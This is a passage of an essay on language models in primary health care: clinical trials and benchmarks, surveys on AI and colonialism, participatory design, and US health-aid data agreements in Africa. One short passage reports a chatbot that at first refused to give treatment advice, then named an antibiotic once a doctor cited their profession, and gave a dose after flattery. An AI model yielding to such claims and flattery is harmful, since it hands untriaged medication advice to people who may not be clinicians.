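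*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in Kenya, using written cases from 145 nurses. The 51 Kenyan doctors scored 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with medical guidelines, while the five models scored between 4.25 and 4.72. But the test conditions favoured the models. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. They wrote a median of 100 words, as if advising a competent nurse, while the models had instructions to act as a professor of primary health care and wrote between 377 and 1,015 words. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that some of the doctors' low scores may reflect sensible allowances for what a clinic can afford.

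GPT-4o did very well in Rwanda but had no clear effect on treatment failure at Penda. In a benchmark, someone has already asked the right questions, examined the patient and written down what matters. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this explains the gap by giving their model the physician's observations in place of the health worker's, and found that better information solved only a small part of the problem. The model's suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

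African organisations are also adapting models themselves, though local control over a model does not guarantee its quality. HelpMum, in Nigeria, gave one model extra training on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health and another on 9,000 about vaccination. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), by Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues at HelpMum, concludes that such training can improve a model when clinicians have selected good data, but can make it worse when the data are poor.

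Research also lags behind the technology. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, studied Nigerian health workers with and without ChatGPT-3.5, which was several generations old when the article appeared that November. GPT-4o is also out of date, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment. A newer model would probably give better advice, but the advice would help only if clinicians followed it, and most patients would still recover without it.

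### A co-designed chatbot in China

P&P Care is a Chinese chatbot that runs on a small OpenAI model. Patients use it directly, whereas Penda's tool advises clinicians. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed it through co-design and reported the work in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*. The team was based mainly at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences and Peking Union Medical College and included researchers from the technology company Tencent.

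Twelve patients, eight caregivers and 16 health workers from Beijing joined workshops where they and the researchers played each other's roles. Li and colleagues say this role-play guards against tokenism, a common complaint about participation. The team added speech recognition to the product because many older people and people who read poorly preferred to speak. In a pilot in mountainous areas, only four of ten consultations were completed, and the engineers adapted the software to weak internet connections.

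The trial enrolled 2,113 people in 11 provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Everyone used the same co-designed chatbot, and the researchers randomised who received e-learning, a set of short videos on how to use it, such as how to begin and end a conversation. Assessors read the conversations and scored each person's awareness of their own health needs from 1 to 5. The average was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without them, which is good evidence that the videos improved the conversations. The trial did not test co-design, although its title could suggest that it did. For that, the researchers would have needed a second chatbot made without the workshops.

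There was also no usual-care group. Li and colleagues explain that doctors were too scarce and did not want to be recorded. They instead compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recorded consultations at ordinary clinics, and the chatbot scored much higher, including on diagnosis. This comparison is weak because the patients were not randomised and the two kinds of conversation were easy to tell apart. In 39% of the ordinary consultations, the clinician also examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest or measuring blood pressure, which a chatbot cannot do.

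Rural participants gained 0.53 points from the videos, compared with 0.73 for urban participants. The difference is only just larger than chance would readily produce, but it runs against the aim of a project meant for places with few doctors. Li and colleagues suggest that rural participants may have engaged less with the videos, but they did not track who watched them. They also write that the videos narrowed the urban-rural gap. That can be true only if rural participants would have scored higher than urban ones without the videos, which would mean they were not the group that most needed help with the chatbot.

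### Better care and access to care

The Penda and Kano studies tested the quality of care for people who had already reached a clinic, the first step in getting care. The Rwandan and Kenyan benchmarks tested written answers. The Chinese trial came closest to testing access, because local teams recruited people in their communities, but it did not measure whether anyone got treatment they would otherwise have missed.

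Quality of care is reasonable to test. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Bringing more patients to a clinic that misdiagnoses them would not save many lives.

However, the patients in the strongest trial were not the worst-off. They lived in or near a capital city and used a private clinic network with regular audits and electronic records. In the 2025 study, insurance covered more than half of the visits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest the tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards, which have more mistakes to correct. It might, but a rural public clinic may have no electronic records for the model to use and no one to coach clinicians who ignore the alerts.

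An assistant could also affect how many people get care. Jonathan Chen, a physician and data scientist at Stanford University, told Michigan Public that he hopes AI will draft notes and give clinicians time for more patients. AI Consult has not yet saved clinicians time. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If clinicians' time were the only limit, visits that much longer would mean about a fifth fewer patients a day. In the 2026 trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may be avoidable.

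A language model could be compared with a low-cost alternative instead of with no help at all. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced simple reminders based on fixed rules, along with other efforts to improve quality. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90%, although the rules covered only some common conditions. Hiring a doctor is a more expensive alternative. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which posting one additional doctor to a public clinic improved the quality of care and patients' health. At 4 cents a patient, a language model could be worth having even if it did far less good than a doctor, provided that a health ministry did not use it as a reason to leave the doctor's post empty.

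## What patients, communities and experts say, and what participation gives them

The trials of language-model assistants measured errors and treatment failures, but not whether patients thought the money should have gone on a language model, a doctor or something else. Decolonial writers' demands also need the support of the people they are meant to help. A few surveys and workshops show what some of those people think.

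### What Africans think about AI and colonialism

For *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues surveyed 57 experts, interviewed 28 of them by video and surveyed 672 members of the public. The researchers say no earlier work on colonialism and AI had collected such opinions. The experts had at least five years' experience in fields such as machine learning, public health and health policy, and worked in or on Africa. The members of the public came from South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda.

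| Is there a link between colonialism and AI? | Interviewed experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 57% | 9% |
| Maybe | 7% | 36% |
| No | 36% | 55% |

The study's abstract says experts generally agreed about how relevant colonial history is, but more than a third of those interviewed saw no effect.

The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers asked the experts whether the history of colonialism affects the use of AI for health in former colonies. Members of the public answered a survey question about whether they saw "any connection between AI and colonialism", which did not mention health and had three boxes to tick. An expert could think aloud and respond to follow-up questions, while a survey respondent who had never considered the matter might tick "no".

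Much of the gap comes from how sure people were, since 64% of experts and 45% of the public answered either "yes" or "maybe". The expert figures are imprecise because they come from only 28 interviews. Even if the experts had been a random sample, the true share answering "no" could be from about 21% to 54%, and the top of that range is almost as high as the public's figure. The study clearly shows that experts were far more likely to be certain of a link, but it is weaker evidence that most experts and most of the public disagree.

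The public seemed less dismissive in another part of the survey, which asked whether characteristics such as age, language and income would make an AI health tool work better or worse for the respondent. Most people expected no difference. But their country's colonial history was the characteristic they most often expected to make the tool work worse, and it was not among the experts' top five. Some people may see little connection between colonialism and AI in the abstract but still suspect that a foreign tool will serve them badly.

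South Africans were the most likely to see a definite or possible link (61%). They were also the most likely to expect AI to work worse for them, and Asiedu and colleagues suggest that the country's racial diversity and recent history of apartheid may explain this expectation.

### The experts' reasons

Experts who saw a link to colonialism often gave economic reasons. They said colonial rule left their countries poor, so foreign funders now decide which technologies arrive, and local people own little of them. A Nigerian doctor recalled that the British first studied tropical diseases to protect their own officers, and took an interest in Africans' health once they needed African workers. The doctor said this history makes Nigerians wonder who benefits from foreign health projects today.

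Other reasons concerned inequality within countries. Some of the best hospitals in Malawi and Zambia grew out of Christian missions, and colonial officials in Zambia favoured a few of its 72 ethnic groups. One expert expected English-speaking Kenya and Nigeria to adopt AI faster than French-speaking Senegal and Ivory Coast. A second Nigerian doctor said that colonial-era teachers passed on habits of treating patients that still influence care, and that the records of this care become training data for models.

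Among the sceptics in the study, an Ethiopian pointed out that Ethiopia had never been a colony, and a Ghanaian machine-learning specialist blamed poor leadership and corruption. A Kenyan clinical officer thought that colonial history would not get in the way if developers introduced AI well, but that people would connect a bad launch with colonial injustice. A Kenyan public-health expert said that colonial rule was long ago and Kenyans can now make their own decisions, but also that some people may fear the West wants to use AI to colonise them again.

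Experts broadly agreed that developers should introduce AI carefully if they want people to trust it. A Kenyan policy specialist wanted developers to work with communities and health ministries from the start, and warned that people would see tools that bypass the ministries as "things from the West". A few experts thought AI could do no social good in Africa unless people first dismantled the systems behind it.

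### Whom the survey reached

The public respondents had finished secondary school, could read technical English "very well" and already knew the term "AI" or "machine learning". A commercial survey company recruited them, probably online, and about half were in their twenties. Asiedu and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out many of the most marginalised people, including those who live in rural areas or read poorly. Of the 50 experts whose details the study lists, 11 lived outside Africa.

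Eight of the ten authors did the work at Google or its laboratory DeepMind, and Google develops medical AI for poorer countries. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because the company might prefer to hear that Africans do not associate AI with colonialism, while researchers who specialise in fairness might prefer the opposite. The team excluded experts with ties to Google, and five of the authors are of African origin.

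### Speaking for the public

Most people in this survey did not see AI as a continuation of colonialism, which is evidence against the claim that Africans in general do. The respondents were better educated and more familiar with AI than the average person in their countries.

The answers do not show that the colonial explanation is false. Specialists may know more about whether mission hospitals still influence who gets care, since that is a historical question. Asiedu and colleagues suggest that the experts had already met the ideas of the decolonial movement. That might mean they were better informed, or that they had picked up their profession's vocabulary.

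The survey also left out whether people want to choose or refuse the tools their clinics use, which is the most important question for shifting power. A Ghanaian who sees no link between AI and colonialism might still want a vote on what her clinic buys. The argument from self-determination requires that she want that vote, whether or not she sees the link.

Experts and the public both put education, national income and the divide between town and country among the five things most likely to change how well AI works, so campaigners could start there. An organiser in Kumasi would probably get further by asking who will pay for an AI tool and whether it works in Twi than by asking people to call it colonial.

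### How patients rank research questions

Patients can also take part much earlier, when researchers decide what to study. *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research*, a systematic review, finds that researchers have mostly chosen the topics themselves. It gives two reasons to involve patients: they have a right to a say because they bear the burden of the disease, and research on real problems is more likely to change practice. These reasons are close to the arguments from self-determination and from knowledge.

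The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, has a well-established method for bringing patients, carers and clinicians together in "priority setting partnerships", each usually focused on one health condition. The outline below combines accounts from the Alliance itself, Cochrane's *James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships* and *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders*.

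1. A patient, carer, clinician or researcher proposes a partnership, and a steering group forms to run it.
2. The group sends out a survey asking what people want research to find out.
3. It sorts the replies into a long list of questions and removes those that existing research has already answered.
4. A wide range of patients, carers and clinicians vote on the most important questions, usually online.
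5. About 30 people meet to discuss the top 25 to 30. Each person ranks the questions alone beforehand, small groups then discuss and rank them, and the organisers combine the results.
6. The whole meeting agrees on a top ten, which the partnership publishes and promotes.

Combining ranks favours questions with broad support. Suppose two groups rank a question about pain at night first and a third group ranks it sixth, while all three rank a question about tiredness second. Tiredness comes out ahead with the lower total, six against eight, even though no group ranked it first. A problem that is severe for a few patients can lose this way, which is why the final discussion matters.

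The partnerships' priorities differ from what researchers usually study. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the treatments named in those priorities with those in registered trials. The priorities put more emphasis on treatments other than drugs, while the trials mostly tested drugs. The priorities included only 126 mentions of treatments, according to a later correction by Crowe and colleagues. Clinicians had also helped to choose the priorities, so the comparison is good evidence that shared priorities differ from trials, but it cannot show what patients would have chosen alone.

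Patients can also affect what a study measures. According to *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, a partnership on dementia listed quality of life, independence and managing behaviour, as well as disease progression. A developer could use such a list to choose what a model predicts. Predicting when someone will need help to dress might be more useful to a family than predicting a memory score.

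But the method does not give patients control of research. The James Lind Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* gives the aim as making funders "aware" of what matters to the people who use research. Funders can still choose to fund research outside the top ten priorities. Staley, Crowe and colleagues, who interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships, note that few studies have examined what happens to the priorities afterwards.

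Removing answered questions could also hide the problems of underserved patients. A patient's main complaint may be that she cannot get a drug already known to work. Because research has answered whether the drug works, her complaint would disappear from the list unless the steering group rewrote it as a question about how to deliver the drug.

### Chatbot workshops in Latin America

Unlike a ranking method, which starts with patients' questions, technology projects often start with the technology. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes eight workshops held in May and June 2024 with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in Britain. The researchers spent the first half of each day on health care in general, to leave open the possibility that digital technology would not be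 appropriate.

Participants looked at simple line drawings of people talking and made up a story about what was happening. This let them use their own experience without revealing it. Most workshops separated professionals from other citizens, because patients might not speak freely in front of doctors. The researchers paid everyone the national minimum hourly wage.

The most common obstacle in the stories was the cost of medicine, transport or a missed day's work. Others were distance, empty pharmacies and a lack of doctors or appointments. Some obstacles would be hard for an outsider to guess. A participant in Lima said clinics turn away older people who come without an adult child. In Huancayo, in the Andes, women described husbands and in-laws who would not let them see a doctor, especially a male one. An Ecuadorian in Cardiff said criminals extort money from pharmacies and steal their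 supplies.

The researchers then introduced a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, that played a character from each group's story. Participants wanted a tool that would work over WhatsApp, explain where to go for care, and offer help between appointments. They worried that it might leak personal data, encourage people to medicate themselves, or replace human staff. In Córdoba, professionals discussed how easily a company could use a chatbot's apparent empathy to sell services.

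Some participants said that a chatbot should never diagnose or prescribe. One doctor showed how hard this would be to guarantee. The chatbot at first refused to recommend treatment, but it named an antibiotic after the doctor mentioned their profession and gave a dose after some flattery.

The first half of the day produced the most useful evidence about need, because nobody had yet suggested a solution. A chatbot can tell a woman in Huancayo where the clinic is, but it can't pay her fare or restock the pharmacy. In the second half, participants were asked about the risks and opportunities of a chatbot, so what they wanted from one doesn't show that they would have chosen to spend money on it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they were already interested in conversational agents. The workshops also required Spanish, although the project was partly about Peru, which has 48 Indigenous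 languages.

### Participation without power

The people at these workshops could speak but had no decisions to make, and critics say this is typical. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* reports that, in a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority consulted communities on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* criticises AI organisations for funding advisory councils and then deciding for themselves whether to follow the advice.

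*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) shows that inviting people to participate without giving them more power is an old problem. In the 1920s, Britain governed parts of Africa through local chiefs, which let colonial officials claim that Africans took part in government while the chiefs enforced colonial rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, American companies had office workers help design new technology in order to improve the product and cut costs. Scandinavian researchers used similar methods in the same decades, but they aimed to give workers more control over their wages and tasks.

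Birhane and colleagues quote the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without redistributing power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Arnstein thought such participation helps the powerful, because they can say they considered every side. The criticism comes from inside the industry, since six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and Birhane did the research as a DeepMind intern.

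Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, applies the criticism to international AI governance. Png borrows the phrase "paradox of participation" from earlier writers to describe cases where people are included but the structures that harm them remain. For example, a committee can add members from Ghana and Bolivia while the same countries still set the agenda and control the money.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 projects that tested AI in African settings. In one health example, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans of unborn babies for a study led from Barcelona. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were credited as co-authors for collecting images, but none had a role in design or analysis. The study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of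 expensive computers does not explain this division of labour.

### Projects that communities control

Some communities have kept the power to refuse companies access to their data. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech-recognition software. Birhane and colleagues write that the community then did not share them with companies. It insisted that Māori people build any tools based on the recordings and be the first to benefit.

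San communities in southern Africa have set similar rules for research on themselves, including health research. In 2010 geneticists published genetic data from San people, and San leaders objected that nobody had consulted them. The South African San Institute published the San Code of Research Ethics in 2017. It asks researchers to develop their idea with the San, then follow a San Council process that covers approval of the project and later publications. The code has no legal force of its own, but the San can refuse to work again with an institution that breaks it. The code gives the community a say in which problems are studied, as well as a veto, which none of the clinical AI projects described earlier gave to patients.

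The members of Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people who work on African languages, set their own research agenda, voted on meeting agendas and had ways to object to decisions. They published their results openly so that anyone could build on them, which meant giving up control over later uses. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can use such work to improve their own products without helping the people who speak the languages. Māori speakers instead kept control by withholding their data, and so went without any useful tool that an outsider might have built.

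Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a project's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, funding and access to models that the project needs. For example, Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, led a critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models answer health questions. The team decided what to criticise and propose, but could not carry out its proposals without resources that others controlled. Across the 12 projects, African teams that controlled only the design achieved partial independence at most.

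This pattern is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They are also generous in counting a team with a grant as controlling its own infrastructure, since the funder can't withdraw the money at will during the funded period. One of the most independent projects relied on a grant from the American Hewlett Foundation. When such a grant ends, the team may be as dependent as the others.

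### In defence of consultation

Consulting patients can improve a tool even when it gives them no more power. The Chinese co-design workshops led engineers to add speech recognition for people who read poorly, which helps those people whether or not they had a vote. The critics' complaint applies when an organisation presents consultation as if it gave patients control, or uses it to avoid giving them any.

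Participation may also build power slowly. Birhane and colleagues, who want participation in AI to grow, list new skills, networks and confidence among its benefits and argue that cost-benefit analysis can miss them. Their argument is plausible, and Masakhane may be an example, but it is also easy to claim benefits that nobody can measure. An organisation that says its workshops empowered people should be able to name something those people later did with that power.

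Another defence is that patients may not want to run a project. Learning enough about a model to judge it takes time, and a woman with two jobs may prefer that someone she trusts do it. But she can delegate the work and keep the authority, as people do when they elect a representative. This requires that she can replace the representative and that the representative has the power to make decisions.

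Panels convened by companies also lack a democratic mandate. Birhane and colleagues argue that such participation cannot replace democratic politics, so 12 patients chosen by a software firm have no right to overrule an elected government's health policy. This limits what a panel should decide, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the firm. *Participatory AI (2025)* proposes a framework for adapting participatory design to large models, with the aim of making AI answerable to the communities it affects. Whether a panel achieves that depends on what it can require the developer to do.

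### A list of decisions

The simplest way to tell whether participants have power or are only being consulted is to list the decisions they can make or block. The table does this for five of the cases above.

| Project | Choose the problem | Decide the design | Control money and equipment | Refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Lind Alliance partnership | Recommend, jointly with clinicians | No | No | No veto over funders |
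| Latin American workshops | No | Advise | No | Could leave, with no reported veto over the project |
| African hospitals in the ultrasound study | No | No | No reported control | Not reported |
| Masakhane translation project | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Within the project, but not after publication |
| Māori language project | Yes | Yes | Control of the data | Yes, including outside use of the data |

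A hospital could fill in the same table before it invites patients to discuss a new model. Suppose it sets up a panel on software that predicts missed appointments. If the panel can change the wording of reminders but can't reject the software, the hospital is only consulting it. The panel has power over the decision if it can also cancel the purchase, or spend the money on transport for patients who miss appointments because they can't afford the bus.

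A panel may have less power in practice than its formal rules give it. A veto does little if the hospital has already signed a five-year contract with a large cancellation fee, or if the panel sees the test results only an hour before the vote. Outsiders can check by asking when the panel last rejected something and what the hospital did next. A new panel will have no record to check, so its written rules should state when it votes, what information it receives and whether the hospital can overrule it.

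They should also say who sits on the panel. Birhane and colleagues note that invitations to participate usually miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, lack time or don't know the right people. A panel of retired professionals could have a veto over the appointment software and never hear from a patient who misses appointments because she can't get time off work.

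## Case studies: aid agreements, company partnerships and control of health data

A health ministry can formally veto an aid agreement, a power most patients lack because a hospital can overrule its patient panel. But the veto is hard to use when the donor pays for most of the country's HIV treatment. Since late 2025, the United States has asked dozens of governments for access to health data as part of new aid agreements. Three African governments refused the first terms, and a Kenyan court struck down an agreement that Kenya's president had celebrated in Washington. Over the same period, AI companies have offered African health systems free technology, which may be hard to give up.

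### Health aid in return for data

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, and that September it launched the America First Global Health Strategy. Under it, the State Department negotiates a separate agreement with each country. The partner government promises to spend more on health, and American funding declines over the following years. Most of these agreements come with a second agreement on data sharing.

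The *Letter to Secretary Rubio on Health Data Sharing Agreements with African Countries* (2026), from eight Democratic senators, reports that 34 countries had signed by August 2026, but that only eight of the main agreements and one of the data agreements were public. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) recounts that the State Department posted five agreements in March and removed them days later. Other agreements leaked. The department told the American newsroom ProPublica that it would release the documents once it had finished negotiating with every country. Outsiders' knowledge therefore comes from a minority of the agreements, which may not be typical.

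The United States already had access to African health data through PEPFAR, its programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. PEPFAR built its own systems to collect anonymised data, separate from each government's records, which Trump administration officials and others criticised as inefficient. The new strategy uses each country's own systems and lets American officials log in to them. A single system could be cheaper to run, and the country would keep it after the donor left. But the donor's staff would then have access to another state's records, which the senators say no earlier American health programme required.

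### Uganda's nine data systems

Uganda signed a health aid agreement with the United States on 10 December 2025, in return for up to $1.7 billion over five years. The accompanying data agreement, obtained by ProPublica, gives the United States direct, real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years, two years longer than the funding. These include the central store of health information, laboratory data, data from community health workers, and the system for managing patients' electronic records. American contractors can also get logins.

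Under the agreement, Uganda is to share aggregated data without personal identifiers, for delivering and auditing health care. It may share sensitive personal data only if the patients consent, there is an international health emergency, and no other method would be fast and accurate enough.

The risk to patients depends on whether American logins give access only to aggregated data or also to the records behind them. An aggregated report might show that 42 of the 600 people tested for HIV at a clinic in March were positive, while the record system holds each person's name, test date and result. Access to the totals alone poses a fairly small risk, but if the logins also open the records, patients depend on officials and contractors to look only at what they should. The senators asked the State Department for the technical design of each agreement, which would show how much access the logins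 give.

In allAfrica's *Inside Uganda's Landmark Health Agreement With Washington*, a defender of the deal says that the raw data stay with the Ugandan government. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan digital rights lawyer, doubts that Uganda could control the data once they had left the country. He told ProPublica that countries must choose between exploitation and death, which he called "the essence of digital colonialism".

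His phrase fits the bargaining better than the data terms. A donor can reasonably want to know whether its drugs reach patients, but Uganda could not easily walk away, since American aid had been saving an estimated 170,000 Ugandan lives a year. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, said the United States would never accept such terms itself. Despite giving this access, Uganda will receive 45% less American health funding by 2030 than when Trump returned to office, according to an analyst at the charity Partners in Health.

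Human Rights Watch compared the main US agreements with seven countries. All seven let the United States audit health facilities, usually up to 5% of them, and check compliance with the Helms Amendment, a US law that bars using aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. Their data protections differ a good deal.

| Country | Protection in the main agreement |
|---|---|
| Uganda | Data activities must comply with Uganda's data protection law |
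| Ethiopia | The preamble affirms a right to protect personal data under Ethiopian law |
| Kenya | Kenyan law and the data commissioner's consent apply to information shared for audits |
| Nigeria | "Regulated" access for audits, with no details of the regulation |
| Liberia, Mozambique, Rwanda | "Any data" requested for abortion checks, with no explicit privacy safeguards |

Liberia and Mozambique also lack comprehensive data protection laws, so patients there have little legal protection. A country that fails to provide the data can lose its funding, and Human Rights Watch fears that clinics will respond by refusing abortions that national law allows. Uganda's agreement permits unannounced spot checks at clinics, but it also has the strongest protection against sudden cuts. Before funding is cut, the two governments must look for the cause of a problem and spend 180 days trying to fix it.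 Governments that signed evidently had some room to negotiate.

### The State Department's assurance and the question about AI

The State Department denies that it receives anyone's personal records. Its spokesman told ProPublica in June 2026 that the agreements cover only the aggregated, de-identified data that countries have shared for years. In August, the department said that neither the government nor "any private American companies" receive or review personally identifiable information, according to The Fulcrum's *Senators Criticize Trump Administration’s Demands to Access Health Data*, a republished ProPublica article. In November, the American envoy Carla Benini gave a similar assurance about Kenyan patients, reported in The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026).

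The experts ProPublica consulted warned about what vague terms might permit, but did not report that anyone had misused a record. One concern was that it is sometimes possible to identify people from anonymised data. If only one woman over 70 in a village is on HIV treatment, a table of patients by village, age and sex identifies her without a name. The experts also noted that Liberia's main agreement lacks a clause, standard in American contracts, that would limit the United States to the data it needs.

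Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the data could be used to train AI. In their letter, the senators asked whether American third parties would get any of the data for commercial purposes, including training AI models, and whether patients or their countries could object. They requested answers by 31 August. The State Department declined to discuss the letter, and no answers were public by late October, according to *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026).

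The denial about personal information does not resolve the senators' concern, because companies can train models on records without names. Whether records of individual patients leave the country matters more. Monthly totals might help a company forecast demand for a drug, but they cannot be used to train a model to read X-rays. If Uganda shares only totals, fears that companies will use its data to build American diagnostic software are probably exaggerated. The fears are reasonable if de-identified individual records also leave, which could happen even if the State Department's assurance is true.

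### The Havasupai samples

From 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, hoping the research would help with the diabetes that was common in the tribe. Researchers later used the samples for unrelated studies that Ghassemi and Mohamed describe, including work on inbreeding and migration. This is one of the best-known misuses of an Indigenous people's health data, and removing names would not have prevented it.

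A member of the tribe learned of the other studies in 2003, when she attended a doctoral presentation at the university. The work on migration was especially offensive because it contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon. Members sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the remaining blood, as Amy Harmon reported that year in The New York Times. The geneticist in charge maintained that she had permission for wider research, and the consent form did refer broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders". Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether that wording was enough.

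Much of the harm was to the tribe as a group. A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai can shame every member without identifying anyone. An assurance about personally identifiable information does not prevent that harm, and a rule limiting what the data can be used for would protect people better. As written, Uganda's agreement is stricter than the Havasupai consent form because it limits use of the data to delivering and auditing care.

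Rights over samples and data can be hard to enforce. The Havasupai could sue an American university in American courts, and it still took them years to get their blood back. The senators asked how foreign patients would enforce their privacy rights over data held in the United States, and who would be liable for misuse. Data used in machine learning is also harder to return than blood, because a company cannot easily remove one group's records from a model already trained on them.

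### Refusals by Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana

Zambia had strong reasons to sign the health deal quickly. *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the United States paid for 84% of Zambia's HIV programme in 2024 and that 1.3 million Zambians take HIV drugs. But the United States also wanted better access to Zambia's copper and other minerals. According to a leaked State Department memo, reported by The New York Times in March 2026, the United States would get its way only by showing it was willing to withdraw support from Zambia "on a massive scale". PEPFAR's chief science officer resigned in protest.

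Zambia held out for ten months and signed its health financing agreement with the United States on 8 October, after the United States agreed to remove the clauses on patient data and biological specimens. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the United States will contribute $1.52 billion over five years and Zambia $975 million. The two governments are negotiating separately over minerals. Zambia's health minister said that no version of the health agreement had mentioned minerals. Human Rights Watch describes a leaked draft that made the whole agreement conditional on a second, unpublished agreement, which reportedly required mining reforms.

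The new terms leave the United States some influence over Zambia's data, because a funder can affect what a health data system records even without direct access to it. American money will help to expand the country's health data systems and make its records on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and outbreaks work together.

Zimbabwe objected mainly to the terms of exchange. An official quoted in The Kansas City Defender's *The Trump Administration's Extortion Plan to Harvest African Biological Data* said the country would have supplied "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments. This resembles the colonial trade in which a territory exported cotton and bought back cloth.

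Ghana's cabinet rejected a US offer of about $109 million over five years. Explaining the decision in New York in September, President John Mahama said the deal would have required Ghana to hand over its medical records and its pathogen profile, or data on the disease-causing organisms found there (The Ghanaian Chronicle, *Beyond "Humiliating* (2026)). In October he said the Americans had returned and were willing to change or remove the clauses Ghana disliked (*US engaging Ghana to review rejected health compact agreement* (2026)). Ten days later the health minister was studying a revised proposal and said he felt no pressure to accept it (*Gov’t reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection* (2026)).

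Zambia's case shows that a country that depends on a donor can get data clauses removed, but not how often refusal works or why it worked this time. The leak embarrassed the State Department, and Zambia had minerals that Washington wanted, leverage that Malawi or Liberia may not have. Ghana also had less to lose than most countries, since it was offered about $22 million a year, compared with up to $340 million for Uganda.

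These cases are even weaker evidence about health. ProPublica reports that the loss of aid was already devastating in the three countries that refused. But the United States had cut aid around the world before the negotiations began, so some patients would have lost treatment whatever their governments decided. To estimate how refusing affected health, someone would have to compare these countries with similar ones that signed, and allow for how badly the earlier cuts had hit each. Until someone does, we can't tell whether Zambia's stand on the data clauses led to a few months of delay or to many deaths.

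### Kenya's agreement in court

Kenya was the first country to sign, on 4 December 2025. The United States promised up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya agreed to give access to health data for seven years. The agreement surprised some observers because Kenya had championed data sovereignty. Kenya's policy treats data as a strategic national asset, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

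Within days, Senator Okiya Omtatah and a non-profit sued members of the government. Omtatah argued that broad foreign access to sensitive data threatened the constitutional right to privacy, and that Parliament should have had a say. More than 50 groups supported the challenge. On 19 December the High Court suspended the agreement until it could hear the case.

The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026. *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (allAfrica, 2026) describes the reasons the court gave in October. The government had argued that the suspension endangered programmes for about 1.4 million Kenyans. The judges accepted that people who depended on treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria might die if the suspension continued, and that no later judgment could reverse those deaths. They did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional.

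On 8 December, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both the health agreement and the data agreement unconstitutional and void with immediate effect. She found that the government had breached Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability, according to the health-rights group KELIN in *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework … Unconstitutional* (2026). She refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days.

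According to KELIN, the court objected to how the government made the agreements, but did not rule that foreign access to Kenyan health data is unlawful. The government might therefore be able to sign similar terms after consulting the public properly. An appeal is also possible.

The disagreement between the two courts closely matches the one between benefits and self-determination. The Court of Appeal was most concerned about patients who could die without treatment. The High Court held that the executive cannot commit Kenyans to a binding agreement without meaningful public participation, and its ruling did not depend on whether the agreement would improve their health. Both concerns are legitimate, but patients on HIV treatment would be the ones harmed if American money stopped before anything replaced it. Opponents of the agreement told the Court of Appeal that Kenya had already increased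 its own funding to cover possible shortfalls.

Kenya is the clearest case here of people outside the government stopping a health-data project. They needed a constitution that requires public participation, judges willing to enforce it, and activists able to sue. The case shows that citizens can block such an agreement, but not whether most patients wanted them to.

### Company programmes and tied aid

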